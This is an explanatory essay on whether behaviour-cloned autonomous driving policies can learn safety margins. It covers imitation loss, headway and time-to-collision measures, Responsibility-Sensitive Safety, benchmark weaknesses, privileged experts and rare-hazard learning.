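# Can a driving policy learn safety margins by imitation when its training labels do not state them?

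## Behaviour cloning, command labels and safety margins

Behaviour cloning trains a driving program to imitate a driver. A person, or another program in a simulator, drives a car while a recorder stores the sensor data and the driver's actions. Engineers then fit a function, usually a neural network, to reproduce those actions from the sensor data. They call the function a policy and each recorded stretch of driving a demonstration. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to ALVINN, a network that turned raw camera images directly into steering commands.

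Good drivers leave a safety margin. They keep their distance from the car ahead and slow down beside parked vans where a child might step out. A recording of their driving contains speeds, pedal positions and the car's path, but not how much room the driver meant to leave or which hazard it was for. Whether a policy can learn the margin from such recordings alone depends a good deal on what the labels contain, how the margin is measured and what kind of test the policy must pass.

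### Training pairs and the imitation loss

The training data consist of *N* pairs, each with a situation *s* and the action *a* that the demonstrator took in it. The situation usually includes camera images or a bird's-eye map of the scene, together with the vehicle's own speed. Training looks for parameters θ of the policy π that make the average error small:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi_\theta(s_i),\, a_i\big)$$

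The function ℓ measures how far the policy's action is from the demonstrator's. It is typically the squared difference for a continuous quantity such as acceleration, and cross-entropy for a choice among separate options. Cross-entropy falls as the policy gives more probability to the option the demonstrator chose.

Suppose a demonstrator closing on a slower car decelerated at 0.3 m/s², and the half-trained policy predicts 0.1 m/s². The squared error is 0.04. Training adjusts θ in small steps to reduce such errors across the whole dataset, then leaves it fixed. The policy then outputs an action for each new situation without a demonstrator.

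The recorded actions are this formula's only source of information about good driving. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, contrasts learning from demonstrations with reinforcement learning, in which the learner receives positive or negative rewards for its own behaviour. A designer can use those rewards to penalise near misses, but the imitation loss has no term for near misses unless the designer adds a risk target, an explicit training signal about danger.

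### Commands, paths and demonstrators

The action in each pair is the command label. It can be the steering, throttle and brake values at that instant, or the path the car went on to follow, given as a series of future positions (waypoints). Paths are now the usual choice because, according to *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), they reflect the planned manoeuvre more consistently than low-level commands do and contain less noise. A policy that outputs waypoints needs a controller, a small separate program that converts them into steering, throttle and brake values.

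The choice of label matters somewhat for safety margins. Timed waypoints that bunch together before a crossing show that the driver slowed in advance, while a single brake value captures only one instant of the slowing. Neither kind of label includes the driver's reason for slowing.

Demonstrators differ too. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, a dataset and benchmark for driving planners, which includes 1,282 hours of driving recorded in Boston, Pittsburgh, Las Vegas and Singapore. The team used only human drivers because a planner that learns from partly automated driving may imitate the automation's less desirable habits. They instructed the drivers to drive safely and in a natural style.

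In a simulator, the demonstrator can be a privileged expert, a driving program that receives information the learner will not have, such as the exact position of a car that a van hides from the camera. In *Learning by Cheating*, an agent with access to the simulator's ground truth supervised a second agent that had only vision. Designers can build such an expert to drive like a human, with ordinary following distances and unhurried braking. Unlike a human driver, though, the expert may have a safety margin written into its program as a number that someone could look up. For example, PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner with privileged information that was not designed to pass for human, chooses among candidate paths with a score that, as *NAVSIM* (2024) explains, includes a threshold on time to collision. A policy that imitates PDM-Closed gains nothing from this threshold, because the label it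 receives is still only a path or a set of pedal values.

Some simulated experts have no such number either. The training set of Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark, holds 2 million frames from 10,000 short clips, according to *Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *iPad* (2025) identifies the demonstrator as Think2Drive, a program that learned to drive by reinforcement learning. Policies trained on this set copy whatever distances Think2Drive's reward produced, which may not resemble a human driver's.

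### Four measures of a safety margin

A safety margin is the distance, time or braking reserve between a vehicle and a possible collision. For example, a car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) might have a distance margin of 40 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | Free road between the two cars | 40 m |
| Time headway | Time the rear car needs to cover the gap at its present speed | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 s |
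| Time to collision | Time until impact if both cars keep their speed and heading | 40 ÷ (20 − 15) = 8 s |
| Required braking | Constant deceleration that brings the rear car down to the front car's speed just as the gap closes | (20 − 15)² ÷ (2 × 40) ≈ 0.31 m/s² |

If the front car holds its 15 m/s, the rear car has eight seconds before a collision and needs to slow at only 0.31 m/s², which it can do by easing off the accelerator. If the front car instead brakes to a standstill at 8 m/s², it stops within about 14 m, which leaves the rear car 54 m. The rear car then needs to brake at 3.7 m/s² if it reacts at once, or at 5.9 m/s² if it reacts after one second.

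Time to collision can also miss a danger. If one car follows 5 m behind another and both travel at 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, but the headway is a quarter of a second. A policy can therefore look careful by one measure and reckless by another, so a claim about caution means little without the measure it is based on.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Some engineers have written the margin down. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that translates the legal duty of care into mathematics. For one car following another, they start from a worst case. The front car brakes at up to *b*<sub>f</sub>. The rear car goes on accelerating at up to α for a response time ρ, by which time it has reached a speed *u*, and only then brakes, at no less than *b*<sub>r</sub>,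 until it stops. With *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub> as the present speeds of the rear and front cars, the smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{v_r+u}{2}\,\rho + \frac{u^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right), \qquad u = v_r + \alpha\rho$$

A negative result counts as zero. The term with ρ is the distance the rear car covers during its response time, calculated from the average of its speeds at the start and end of that time. The next term is the rear car's braking distance from the higher speed *u*, and the last is the front car's stopping distance.

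Whether a gap is safe depends heavily on the parameters. With illustrative values of 1 s for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car, the two cars in the table would need 21 + 60.5 − 14.1 = 67.4 m, so a gap of 40 m is dangerous. With a response time of 0.5 s and braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car, the required gap falls to 32.9 m, so 40 m is safe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect such differences because an automated car usually reacts faster than a person and can brake more effectively, and they want regulators to settle the values. Without a limit on the front car's braking, the last term vanishes and the rear car must treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, which would prevent a normal flow of traffic.

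When the gap becomes unsafe, the rear car must make what they call a proper response, which means braking by at least *b*<sub>r</sub> after the response time and for as long as the danger lasts. They prove by induction that a car which always does this never runs into the car ahead, provided that the car ahead does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes the approach more as a way to break safety into concrete, checkable conditions than as a guide to safe driving.

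The rule specifies the hazard, sudden braking by the car in front, and how severe a case the gap must cover. None of its four parameters appears in a command label. A recorded gap of 40 m could come from a driver who breaks the rule under the first set of values or from one who obeys it under the second.

### What it would mean to internalise a margin

A policy has internalised a margin in a weak sense if it reproduces the margin in scenes like those in its training data. For example, a policy trained on motorway driving might keep two seconds behind the next car on a motorway. Testing on similar scenes can establish that the policy does this, but not why. It may be responding to the car ahead, or to something else that usually accompanies that following distance.

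Others might look for a policy with an extra output that indicates danger, such as an estimated probability of collision. But the policy may not act on that output. UniAD, a widely cited driving network, perceives road users and predicts their movements as steps towards a plan. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues noticed that it did both well, but that its planning component made little use of the results. They offer this only as a possible explanation for its poor driving.

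In the most demanding sense, a policy has internalised a safety margin if it keeps a suitable margin when the scene changes, and does so because of the hazard. This is the test that matters for a car on the road, and "internalise" has this sense from here on. The suitable margin depends on conditions. If rain halves the braking power of both cars, the second safe distance above grows from 32.9 m to 55.6 m, so a policy that still holds 40 m is too close. A proper test therefore needs an unseen scenario, meaning a type of situation absent from training, and a measure of caution, such as whether the policy slows earlier or leaves more room where there is a hazard. Counting crashes is too coarse, since a policy can follow too closely for a long time before anyone ahead brakes.

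### Open-loop and closed-loop testing

An open-loop test compares the policy's output with a recording of a human driver. The output does not affect the next frame, which shows the car where the human drove it. In a closed-loop test, nearly always run in a simulator, the policy drives the car, so its actions affect the situations it encounters next. Covariate shift, the drift into situations that the training data did not contain, can therefore appear only in a closed-loop test.

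A driving policy can have a low open-loop error without seeing the road at all. *NAVSIM* recounts that on nuScenes, where about 75% of scenarios involve trivial straight driving, a small network that received only the car's own motion reached state-of-the-art errors. That network could not see the road, so it could not keep a safety margin from anything on it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, collected published results for seven methods and found no significant correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop performance. UniAD had the smallest error of the seven but the second-lowest driving score.

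Three benchmarks supply much of the evidence on learned driving.

- **nuPlan** combines its human recordings with a simulator that runs a planner in open or closed loop. As Karnchanachari and colleagues define them, the open-loop score counts closeness to the human path, while the closed-loop score combines penalties for at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving against traffic and failing to make progress with a weighted sum of time to collision, route progress, speed-limit compliance and comfort.
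- **NAVSIM** gives a policy real sensor data once, then plays out the four-second path it plans among road users who repeat their recorded movements. Its PDM Score, in the version that *NAVSIM* sets out, multiplies penalties for at-fault collisions and leaving the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort, with weights of 5, 5 and 2.
- **Bench2Drive** has a policy drive 220 short routes in closed loop in the CARLA simulator, each route built around one difficult situation. In the formulas that Wang and colleagues give, the Driving Score multiplies route completion by a penalty factor for each infraction (0.60 for hitting a vehicle, for example), and the Success Rate is the share of routes completed without any infraction.

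Time to collision is the only one of the four margin measures in these scores, and NAVSIM treats it as pass or fail. The subscore drops from 1 to 0 if the time to collision falls below a threshold at any step, so a policy just above the threshold scores the same as one with twice the time to collision. Bench2Drive's Driving Score has no comparable term, and it may penalise caution. *SafeDrive* (2026) lists a penalty factor of 0.70 for driving too slowly, whereas *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) states that Bench2Drive keeps speed out of the Driving Score and reports it separately as Efficiency. Wang and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to researchers using two protocols, of which only CARLA's multiplies the score by the speed penalty. The Bench2Drive protocol also relaxes the time limit. One method, Hydra-NeXt, scores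 65.89 under CARLA's protocol and 73.86 under Bench2Drive's.

A high Driving Score does not indicate caution either. Across eight methods, Wang and colleagues found that it tracked NAVSIM's progress subscore (rank correlation 0.83) more closely than time to collision (0.59) or collision avoidance (0.45). This is weak evidence, because there were only eight published results and the collision subscores all lay between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves little variation to correlate. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues provide clearer evidence. On a ten-route subset of Bench2Drive, they ran a baseline that ignored every sensor and drove at a constant 5 m/s towards the next point on the route. It could not respond to hazards, yet it scored 48.57, against 53.42 for UniAD and 52.37 for VAD, another much-cited network. They also found that the benchmark's default controller had been steering UniAD towards the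 route. When they stopped the controller from doing this, UniAD's score fell to 19.76, while VAD's barely changed.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, brought NAVSIM closer to a closed-loop test. Their second version adds a stage in which the policy plans again from synthetic images, rendered from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. Images near the endpoint of the policy's first plan receive the most weight, so the score reflects recovery from small errors. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score explained 80% of the variance in nuPlan's closed-loop scores, against 70% for a single stage. The new version also waives a penalty when the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising justified manoeuvres, such as crossing briefly into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle, but it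 also waives the penalty for too short a time to collision wherever the human driver fell below the same threshold.

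## What recorded driving says about risk, and what it leaves out

The margins in a recording come from a driver reacting to perceived danger. In the 1970s the psychologists Näätänen and Summala proposed that perceived risk combines how likely the driver believes an event to be with how bad it would be. In their theory, a driver corrects speed or steering only when the product of the two exceeds a personal threshold. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the theory into a program that can drive a simulated car.

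### The Driver's Risk Field

The program multiplies two maps of the road. One is a cost map, which gives each place a number for how bad it would be to end up there: 0 for the driver's own lane, 500 for the ground outside the lane boundary and 2,500 for another car. The other is the Driver's Risk Field, *z*, which represents the driver's belief about where the car might be in the next few seconds. The perceived risk *C* is the sum of the products over all points of a grid:

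$$C = \sum_{x,y} \text{cost}(x,y)\; z(x,y)$$

The field is highest at the car and falls along the predicted path. At a distance *s* ahead, its height is

$$a(s) = p\,(s - v\,t_{la})^2$$

where *v* is the car's speed, *t*<sub>la</sub> the time the driver looks ahead and *p* a constant that sets the steepness. To either side of the path the field falls off in a bell curve, which widens with distance and with the steering angle. The fitted values were 0.0064 for *p* and 3.5 s for the look-ahead time. At 20 m/s the field is therefore 70 m long, with a height of 31.4 at the car and 5.8 at a point 40 m ahead. At 10 m/s it is only 35 m long, so a vehicle 40 m ahead adds nothing to the risk.

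The simulated driver accelerates towards a desired speed as long as *C* stays below the threshold. If *C* rises above it, the driver looks for a steering angle that brings the risk back to the threshold, and slows only if steering is not enough. It does not minimize the risk, so it drifts within its lane as people do.

To set the parameters, Kolekar and colleagues had one volunteer, a 25-year-old man, drive ten laps of a simulator track normally and another ten laps faster. They fitted the field and the cost map to the normal laps alone. To reproduce the faster laps, they changed only the settings that turn risk into action, chiefly the desired speed and the threshold, which they raised from 3,000 to 5,200. They then compared the model with published studies of human drivers in seven kinds of scenario. Like the people in those studies, the model slowed in narrow lanes, moved away from parked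 cars and kept a nearly constant time headway whatever the speed of the car in front.

These comparisons concern the direction of an effect, not its size, and the model's headways were longer than the average driver's. The model also failed to return properly to its lane after overtaking, and it wrongly sped up at junctions because it represents a junction as a larger area of free road. A person slows down there in case traffic appears.

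A test on a real track gave the idea firmer support. For *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021) recruited eight Nissan test drivers. The drivers drove five laps themselves, then rode through twelve automated laps, during which they commented aloud and could take over. In the manual laps, the model's predictions correlated moderately with the drivers' steering (0.69) and slowing (0.64), although the drivers slowed earlier than predicted. For the automated laps, the researchers marked a stretch of track as risky if the driver complained or took over. The share of stretches marked risky rose with the model's risk estimate, closely in bends (r² = 0.98) and less closely beside a parked van (0.59). Both r² values describe a curve fitted to averages over the eight drivers, so they overstate how well the model would predict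 one person's reaction. At the two intersections, the estimate never rose high enough to test the model, but several drivers complained or took over there.

### Perceived risk and time to collision

Time to collision depends only on positions and speeds, so observers with the same measurements get the same value. Perceived risk varies from driver to driver, and it also depends on how bad a collision would be and what is beside the road, such as parked cars that the driver is not on course to hit.

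Time to collision and the risk field can give opposite results. In the earlier example of a car 5 m behind another at the same 20 m/s, the time to collision is infinite, but the risk field has a height of 27 at the car in front, close to its maximum. A shorter time to collision can also leave the modelled risk unchanged, because the field depends only on the driver's own speed and steering, and the cost map contains only the present positions of other vehicles. A car 40 m ahead adds the same risk whether it is moving at 20 m/s or standing still, although in the second case the collision is two seconds away. The model responds to closing speed only as the other car moves deeper into the field. In car-following, the model's perceived risk therefore behaves more like time headway than like time to collision.

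If drivers make corrections only when risk reaches a threshold, most of a recording contains little information about that threshold. A steady gap of 40 m shows only that the driver found 40 m acceptable, and the same driver might have accepted 25 m. Corrections are more informative, but they make up a minority of the recording. Kolekar and colleagues suggest that a learning algorithm could extract perceived risk from recorded trajectories, which requires further assumptions about why the driver acted.

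### How much margins differ between drivers

On motorways, drivers' margins are short and vary widely. *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior* (2018) reports a mean headway of 1.42 s in motorway car-following. Each driver's headways followed a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of large values, so margins vary even for a single driver. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), 1.42 s is a gap of about 43 m. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety would require 103 m under the first set of illustrative values given earlier and 39 m under the second. By that standard, a driver at the mean headway is either far too close or just safe, depending on assumptions about reaction time and brakes.

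Many drivers keep a much shorter headway than the average. In German motorway data from the 1990s, *Single-vehicle data of highway traffic* found that almost a quarter of drivers kept a headway below one second. The most common headway was 0.8 s, roughly a person's reaction time. If two cars travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, the rear driver needs a headway at least as long as their reaction time to avoid a collision, so drivers at 0.8 s have almost no time to spare.

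These figures also vary with driving conditions. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways*, by UDV, the accident research arm of Germany's insurers, reports that gaps under two seconds become more common as traffic gets denser. They are also more common in the left-hand lane, and among car drivers than truck drivers. *Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics* (2026) reports a controlled experiment with repeated measurements of the same eleven drivers, in which the shape of the headway distribution changed with speed. A policy that learned one typical headway would not reproduce this variation.

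Much of the data on such margins contains little information about individual drivers. The highD dataset, a common source for German motorways, consists of drone recordings of more than 110,000 vehicles at six locations. Its positioning error is typically under 10 cm, according to RWTH Aachen University's *highD Dataset*. *Highway traffic data* (Kruber, Wurst and colleagues, 2019) uses it to study the distributions of time headway and time to collision and to find thresholds for rare, critical scenes. But each recording covers only about 420 m of road, and according to Tactics2D's *highD (LevelX)* a vehicle stays in view for a median of 13.6 s. This is enough time to measure a gap accurately, but not to establish whether the driver always follows at that distance or was about to change lanes.

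Other researchers sort the driving by style. In *HAD-Gen*, Wang, Kong and colleagues (2025) assigned each moment of a trajectory to one of three risk levels, using time headway and the inverse of time to collision, which is zero rather than infinite when two cars travel at the same speed. They then grouped drivers as aggressive, normal or cautious by the share of time each spent at each level. In *StyleDrive*, Hao, Jing and colleagues (2025) labelled nearly 30,000 real scenarios from more than 16 drivers in the United States and Singapore as aggressive, normal or conservative. They found substantial differences in how people took the same turn or merge, even in similar scenes without pedestrians or a car ahead. An ordinary dataset for behaviour cloning mixes drivers of all these styles without labelling them.

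### What a command label leaves out

Suppose a driver travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h) lifts off the accelerator and slows at 1 m/s² for three seconds. The car covers 25.5 m and ends at 7 m/s. If the recorder stores ten labels a second, it adds thirty labels of −1 m/s² to the dataset.

In one recording the driver slows because a traffic light 50 m ahead is red, and in another because a child is standing at the kerb. The labels are identical even though the safety margins differ. At the red light, the driver knows where to stop and brakes early for comfort. Waiting would have been safe, since braking from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes only 12.5 m. With the child, the lower speed is itself the margin. If the child steps out 15 m ahead, a driver who takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² stops within about 11 m from 7 m/s, but from 10 m/s hits the child at more than 6 m/s.

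A child waiting at a crossing and a red light look different on camera, so a policy could learn to slow for both, but the label does not identify the child as a reason to brake. If the light is red while the child waits, a policy can reproduce the braking perfectly by responding to the light alone. The driver may have been watching the child, but a recording of pedals and path does not include where the driver looked or what the driver thought.

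Recorded driving also leaves out the actions that the driver rejected. The driver beside the child may have considered moving half a metre towards the centre of the road and decided against it because of an oncoming van, or there may have been no van and the driver did not bother. In both cases, the label is to slow down and keep straight on. A policy trained on it has no information about which alternatives would have been dangerous and which would have been just as good.

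A safety margin helps in the rare case where something goes wrong, and recordings of ordinary driving contain few such cases. In nearly all recordings the child stays on the kerb, so the driver who slowed to 7 m/s and a careless one who passed at 10 m/s both arrive safely, and both recordings enter the dataset as successful driving. Likewise, a driver following at a headway of 0.8 s usually arrives safely, as does one following at 2 s. Even with accident records, the link between margins and accidents can be hard to find. UDV studied stretches of motorway with clusters of accidents attributed to insufficient distance, and found no difference in following distance or speed between them and its comparison sites.

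### Unsafe habits

The drivers discussed so far kept sound margins that the labels fail to explain, but recorded drivers often keep bad ones. Mobileye, the driver-assistance company where Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, argues that a policy trained to predict human driving cannot separate behaviour that is "common and incorrect" from behaviour that is "rare and correct". For example, if most local drivers roll through a stop sign, a policy that copies the majority will do the same, even though the few who stop fully are correct.

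Mobileye has a commercial interest in this argument, because it sells systems that combine learned components with explicit rules and competes with companies that train one large network on human driving. But the motorway figures support the argument. The most common headway in the older German data was 0.8 s, which leaves no time to react.

Developers need not train on everything they record. They can choose their drivers, as the nuPlan team did when it told its drivers to drive safely, and they can grade the recordings afterwards. The labels in *StyleDrive* show how grading might work. Hao and colleagues combined rules about speed, acceleration and distance with the judgement of a vision-language model that watched the video. They marked a clip aggressive if either method flagged it and conservative only if both agreed, and had people check the doubtful cases. A developer could drop every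 clip marked aggressive before training.

Filtering the clips by how well they are driven would remove much bad driving and is probably the easiest remedy available. But the person who grades the clips needs a standard for a sufficient margin, which the labels lack. Hao and colleagues calibrated their rules on statistics of how people actually drive, so a bad habit that most drivers share counts as normal. One of their rules treats a sudden lane change with little room behind as a sign of aggression. A driver who swerves to avoid a fallen ladder could meet that description, so a filter might also discard rare but correct driving. Fixed thresholds on headway and time to collision, like those in *HAD-Gen*, avoid the calibration problem but apply only where there is a vehicle ahead. Even a perfectly selected dataset consists of commands, so the policy gets better examples to copy but no more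 explanation than before.

### Demonstrators who see more than the learner

Even a careful driver can record a margin that is wrong for the policy, if the driver knows something the policy does not. Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues (2024), in *IGDrivSim*, give the example of a car that must drive in fog after learning from recordings made in clear weather. A driver who can see 200 m ahead is safe at 25 m/s. With one second to react and braking of 6 m/s², a car needs 77 m to stop from that speed. A policy that sees only 50 m should therefore drive more slowly, but no demonstration shows this. Researchers call this difference in perception an imitation gap. It can run in either direction, because a person can hear a horn that a car without a microphone cannot, while the car's sensors cover the person's blind spots.

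Grislain and colleagues first showed the effect in a maze. The demonstrator always knew where the goal was and walked straight to it. The learner could see only its immediate surroundings and needed to search, but the demonstrations contained no searching, so it never learned how. When both had the same view, cloning worked well whether that view was full or restricted.

The driving experiments replayed recordings of human drivers from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in a simulator and restricted what the policy could perceive. One set of policies was trained by behaviour cloning alone. Another set was also trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each moment in a collision or off the road. The table gives the share of test scenarios in which the policy collided or left the road at least once, averaged over three training runs.

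| What the policy perceives | Collision, cloning alone | Collision, with penalty | Off road, cloning alone | Off road, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in the recording | 22.2% | 21.2% | 7.8% | 6.7% |
| Only what is within 6 m | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| Only what is within 4 m | 24.3% | 24.3% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| A 120° cone, 4 m deep | 25.2% | 24.7% | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| Own position blurred by 3 m | 22.3% | 20.9% | 8.7% | 7.3% |
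| Vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.0% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 6.9% |

Grislain and colleagues conclude that the imitation gap makes cloned policies less safe and that the penalty for crashing helps to close it. The evidence is weaker for driving than for the maze. A policy that could see only 4 m around it collided in 24.3% of scenarios, but a policy with the full recorded view collided in 22.2%, so most of the collisions had a cause other than the restricted view. The penalty also reduced collisions for the policy with the full view, and by more than it did with either 4 m view. Grislain and colleagues answer that even the full view differs from human perception, which may be true, but a penalty for crashing could also help a policy that has no imitation gap.

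The experiment also did not measure caution. The policies trained with the penalty tended to brake hard when something came into view, whereas human drivers slowed earlier and more smoothly. Braking hard may be the best a policy can do at a given speed when it cannot see far ahead, but a cautious driver in fog would already have been driving more slowly.

The gap is even wider with the privileged experts that demonstrate driving in simulators. Suppose one of fifty parked vans hides a child about to step out. An expert that knows every pedestrian's position passes that van at 3 m/s and the other forty-nine at 10 m/s. All fifty look alike to the learner's camera, so if the learner minimises squared error, its best prediction for every van is the average speed, 9.86 m/s. A driver without the expert's knowledge would slow down for every van, but the expert never demonstrates this.

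Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025), in *LEAD*, tested the effect of removing some of the expert's privileges. They started from PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for the CARLA simulator. PDM-Lite forecasts collisions from the exact positions and speeds of other road users and brakes when it predicts one. This precision lets it drive with what the researchers call "minimal safety margins". A learner that copies those margins has to estimate positions and speeds from camera images and lidar, and its estimates contain errors.

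The new expert ignores road users and traffic lights outside the learner's camera view, so it no longer reacts to hazards that the learner cannot see. It also leaves more room for error. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it forecasts no collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and, when turning across the path of oncoming cars, treats them as larger than they are.

They then trained the same network, TransFuser v5, on an equal amount of data from each expert. Changing the expert raised the network's driving score from 22.5 to 34.1 on Longest6 v2, a benchmark with routes of about 2 km, but only from 83.6 to 84.9 on the short routes of Bench2Drive. The two experts scored almost the same on both benchmarks, so the gain came from demonstrations that the learner could follow with its own sensors, rather than from a higher-scoring expert.

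This is the clearest evidence here that the margins in the demonstrations affect how a cloned policy drives, even though the labels remain ordinary commands. It does not show which change mattered, because Nguyen and colleagues removed the hidden information and widened the margins together. The driving score also does not measure caution directly. The improvement is limited in new places. A later version of the network, with a different design and more data, scored 14.65 on long routes in a simulated town when its training included that town, and 4.04 when it did not.

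The remedy requires access to the demonstrator's program. Engineers can widen a simulated expert's margins by editing a few rules, and somebody has to decide how wide. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether a similar approach would work for human demonstrations. When they combined their simulator data with real recordings, they used only the simulator's perception labels and left out the expert's driving, because its style did not match the human drivers'.

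## Why the imitation loss gives safety margins little weight

Even if the demonstrator keeps a sound margin and sees no more than the policy does, the trained policy may still drive too close. This is because behaviour cloning minimises average error, which can stay almost the same when a margin disappears.

### Errors towards a hazard and away from it

Suppose a demonstrator passes a cyclist with 1.0 m to spare. One predicted path runs 0.6 m closer to the cyclist than the recorded path, leaving 0.4 m, and another runs 0.6 m farther away, leaving 1.6 m. Squared error penalizes both paths equally (0.6² = 0.36). So do absolute error and the Huber loss, which is squared for small errors and absolute for large ones. *DriveDPO* (Shang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the equivalent case for emergency braking, where a path that runs ahead of the recorded one may end in a rear-end collision, while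 one that lags behind it tends to be safe.

The direction of an error matters only if the error is large compared with the margin. A policy that was never more than 5 cm off would leave the cyclist at least 0.95 m. Current policies are much less accurate. Zhang, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization*, tested several in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. On average, the planned positions were 1.86 m from the human driver's for UniAD and 2.53 m for VaVAM, a policy built on a video-generating network. Part of that distance probably lies along the road rather than across it, but the rest could still include large errors towards a hazard.

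Being close to the human path did not make VaVAM's plans safe. Its plans were a median of 1.2 m from the human path in episodes that ended in a collision, compared with 2.0 m in episodes it completed. This does not show that closer imitation causes collisions, because the two groups involve different situations, and a car that crashes early has less time to drift from that path.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Zhang and colleagues smoothed each planned path while keeping its endpoint fixed, without using a map or the positions of other vehicles. The average distance from the human path fell by only 3 cm for VaVAM and rose by only 3 cm for UniAD. Yet HUGSIM's driving score rose by 16.5 points for VaVAM and 9.5 for UniAD. The score also rewards comfort, so some of the gain may have little to do with safety, but a change that hardly affects the imitation loss can greatly affect the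 driving.

The loss also gives the far end of a path more influence on training than the nearer waypoints, because developers usually weight every waypoint equally and errors grow with distance. In VaVAM's plans, the share of waypoints that overlapped another road user rose from 1.2% at the first waypoint to 8.2% at 2.5 seconds, then fell to 3.5% at the end. A car travelling at 10 m/s is 2.5 seconds away from a cyclist 25 m ahead.

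### Rare hazards

Suppose that one frame in 1,000 contains a hazard, and that a half-trained policy has a squared error of 1.0 in those frames and 0.01 everywhere else. The mean loss is

$$0.001 \times 1.0 + 0.999 \times 0.01 \approx 0.011$$

Removing every error in the hazardous frames would lower the loss by 0.001. Reducing the everyday error from 0.010 to 0.009 would lower it by almost the same amount. A slight improvement in ordinary lane-keeping therefore lowers the loss about as much as perfect driving near hazards. A large enough network could eventually achieve both, so the imbalance matters most when training stops early or the network cannot do both.

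One in 1,000 is a realistic figure for unusual scenes. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe an automated search through 6,391,012 miles of Waymo's driving logs for scenarios such as construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in. The search selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%, and human reviewers kept about 30% of those, leaving 0.03% of the total. If hazards made up 0.03% of frames in the example above, reducing the everyday error from 0.0100 to 0.0097 would lower the average loss as much as eliminating all error on the hazardous frames.

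The argument applies only to margins that drivers keep in uncommon situations, such as the extra room they leave behind a lorry with a loose load. A policy has ample data on normal following distance, because ordinary recordings contain hours of following other cars.

The imbalance is even greater in the adjustments that training makes. The gradient determines the size of each adjustment, and for a squared error it is proportional to the error itself. In the example, the error is 1.0 in a hazardous frame and 0.1 in an ordinary one, so a hazardous frame has ten times the effect, but there are 999 ordinary frames for each hazardous one. If the ordinary frames all changed the policy in the same direction, their combined effect would be about 100 times that of the hazardous frame. In practice, their effects differ in direction and partly cancel out.

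### The signal-to-noise argument

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, which Mobileye published in May 2026, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua analyze how well those ordinary pulls cancel. They argue that common situations with more than one correct action produce noise that can drown out what the network learns from rare situations.

The experiment uses an artificial dataset in which 90% of the examples are of one common type. These examples have two correct labels, each recorded half the time, much as drivers in the same traffic might either change lanes or stay put. The remaining 10% consists of many rare inputs, each with one fixed label. The frequency of the *r*-th most common rare input is proportional to *r*<sup>−β</sup>, so a smaller β means a heavier tail of very rare inputs. A network with one hidden layer learns by plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights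 a little after each example.

Take a rare input with probability *p*. In *T* examples it appears about *pT* times, and each time it pushes the relevant weight in the same direction. The common examples push that weight at random. Even when the network has correctly learned that the two labels are equally likely, each new example shows only one of them and pulls the network towards it. These pushes average out to zero, but as in a random walk, their sum drifts by an amount that grows with √*T*. If the input has *d* dimensions, each push moves the relevant weight by only about 1/√*d*. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

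$$\frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}$$

To learn the rare input reliably, the network needs this ratio to be at least about one, which requires

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}$$

For example, with *d* = 100 and constants ignored, an input that makes up one in 1,000 examples takes about 10,000 examples to learn, and appears about ten times among them. An input ten times rarer takes about a million examples, and appears about 100 times among them. The rarer input thus appears less often and also has to appear more times before the network learns it.

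Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua then ask how much data it takes to shrink ε, the share of the data that the network has not yet learned:

$$T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,\epsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta-1)}}$$

Halving ε takes 16 times as much data when β = 2 and 1,024 times as much when β = 1.25. Some set of weights would let the network handle every input correctly, so the difficulty lies in finding those weights by training, not in the size of the network.

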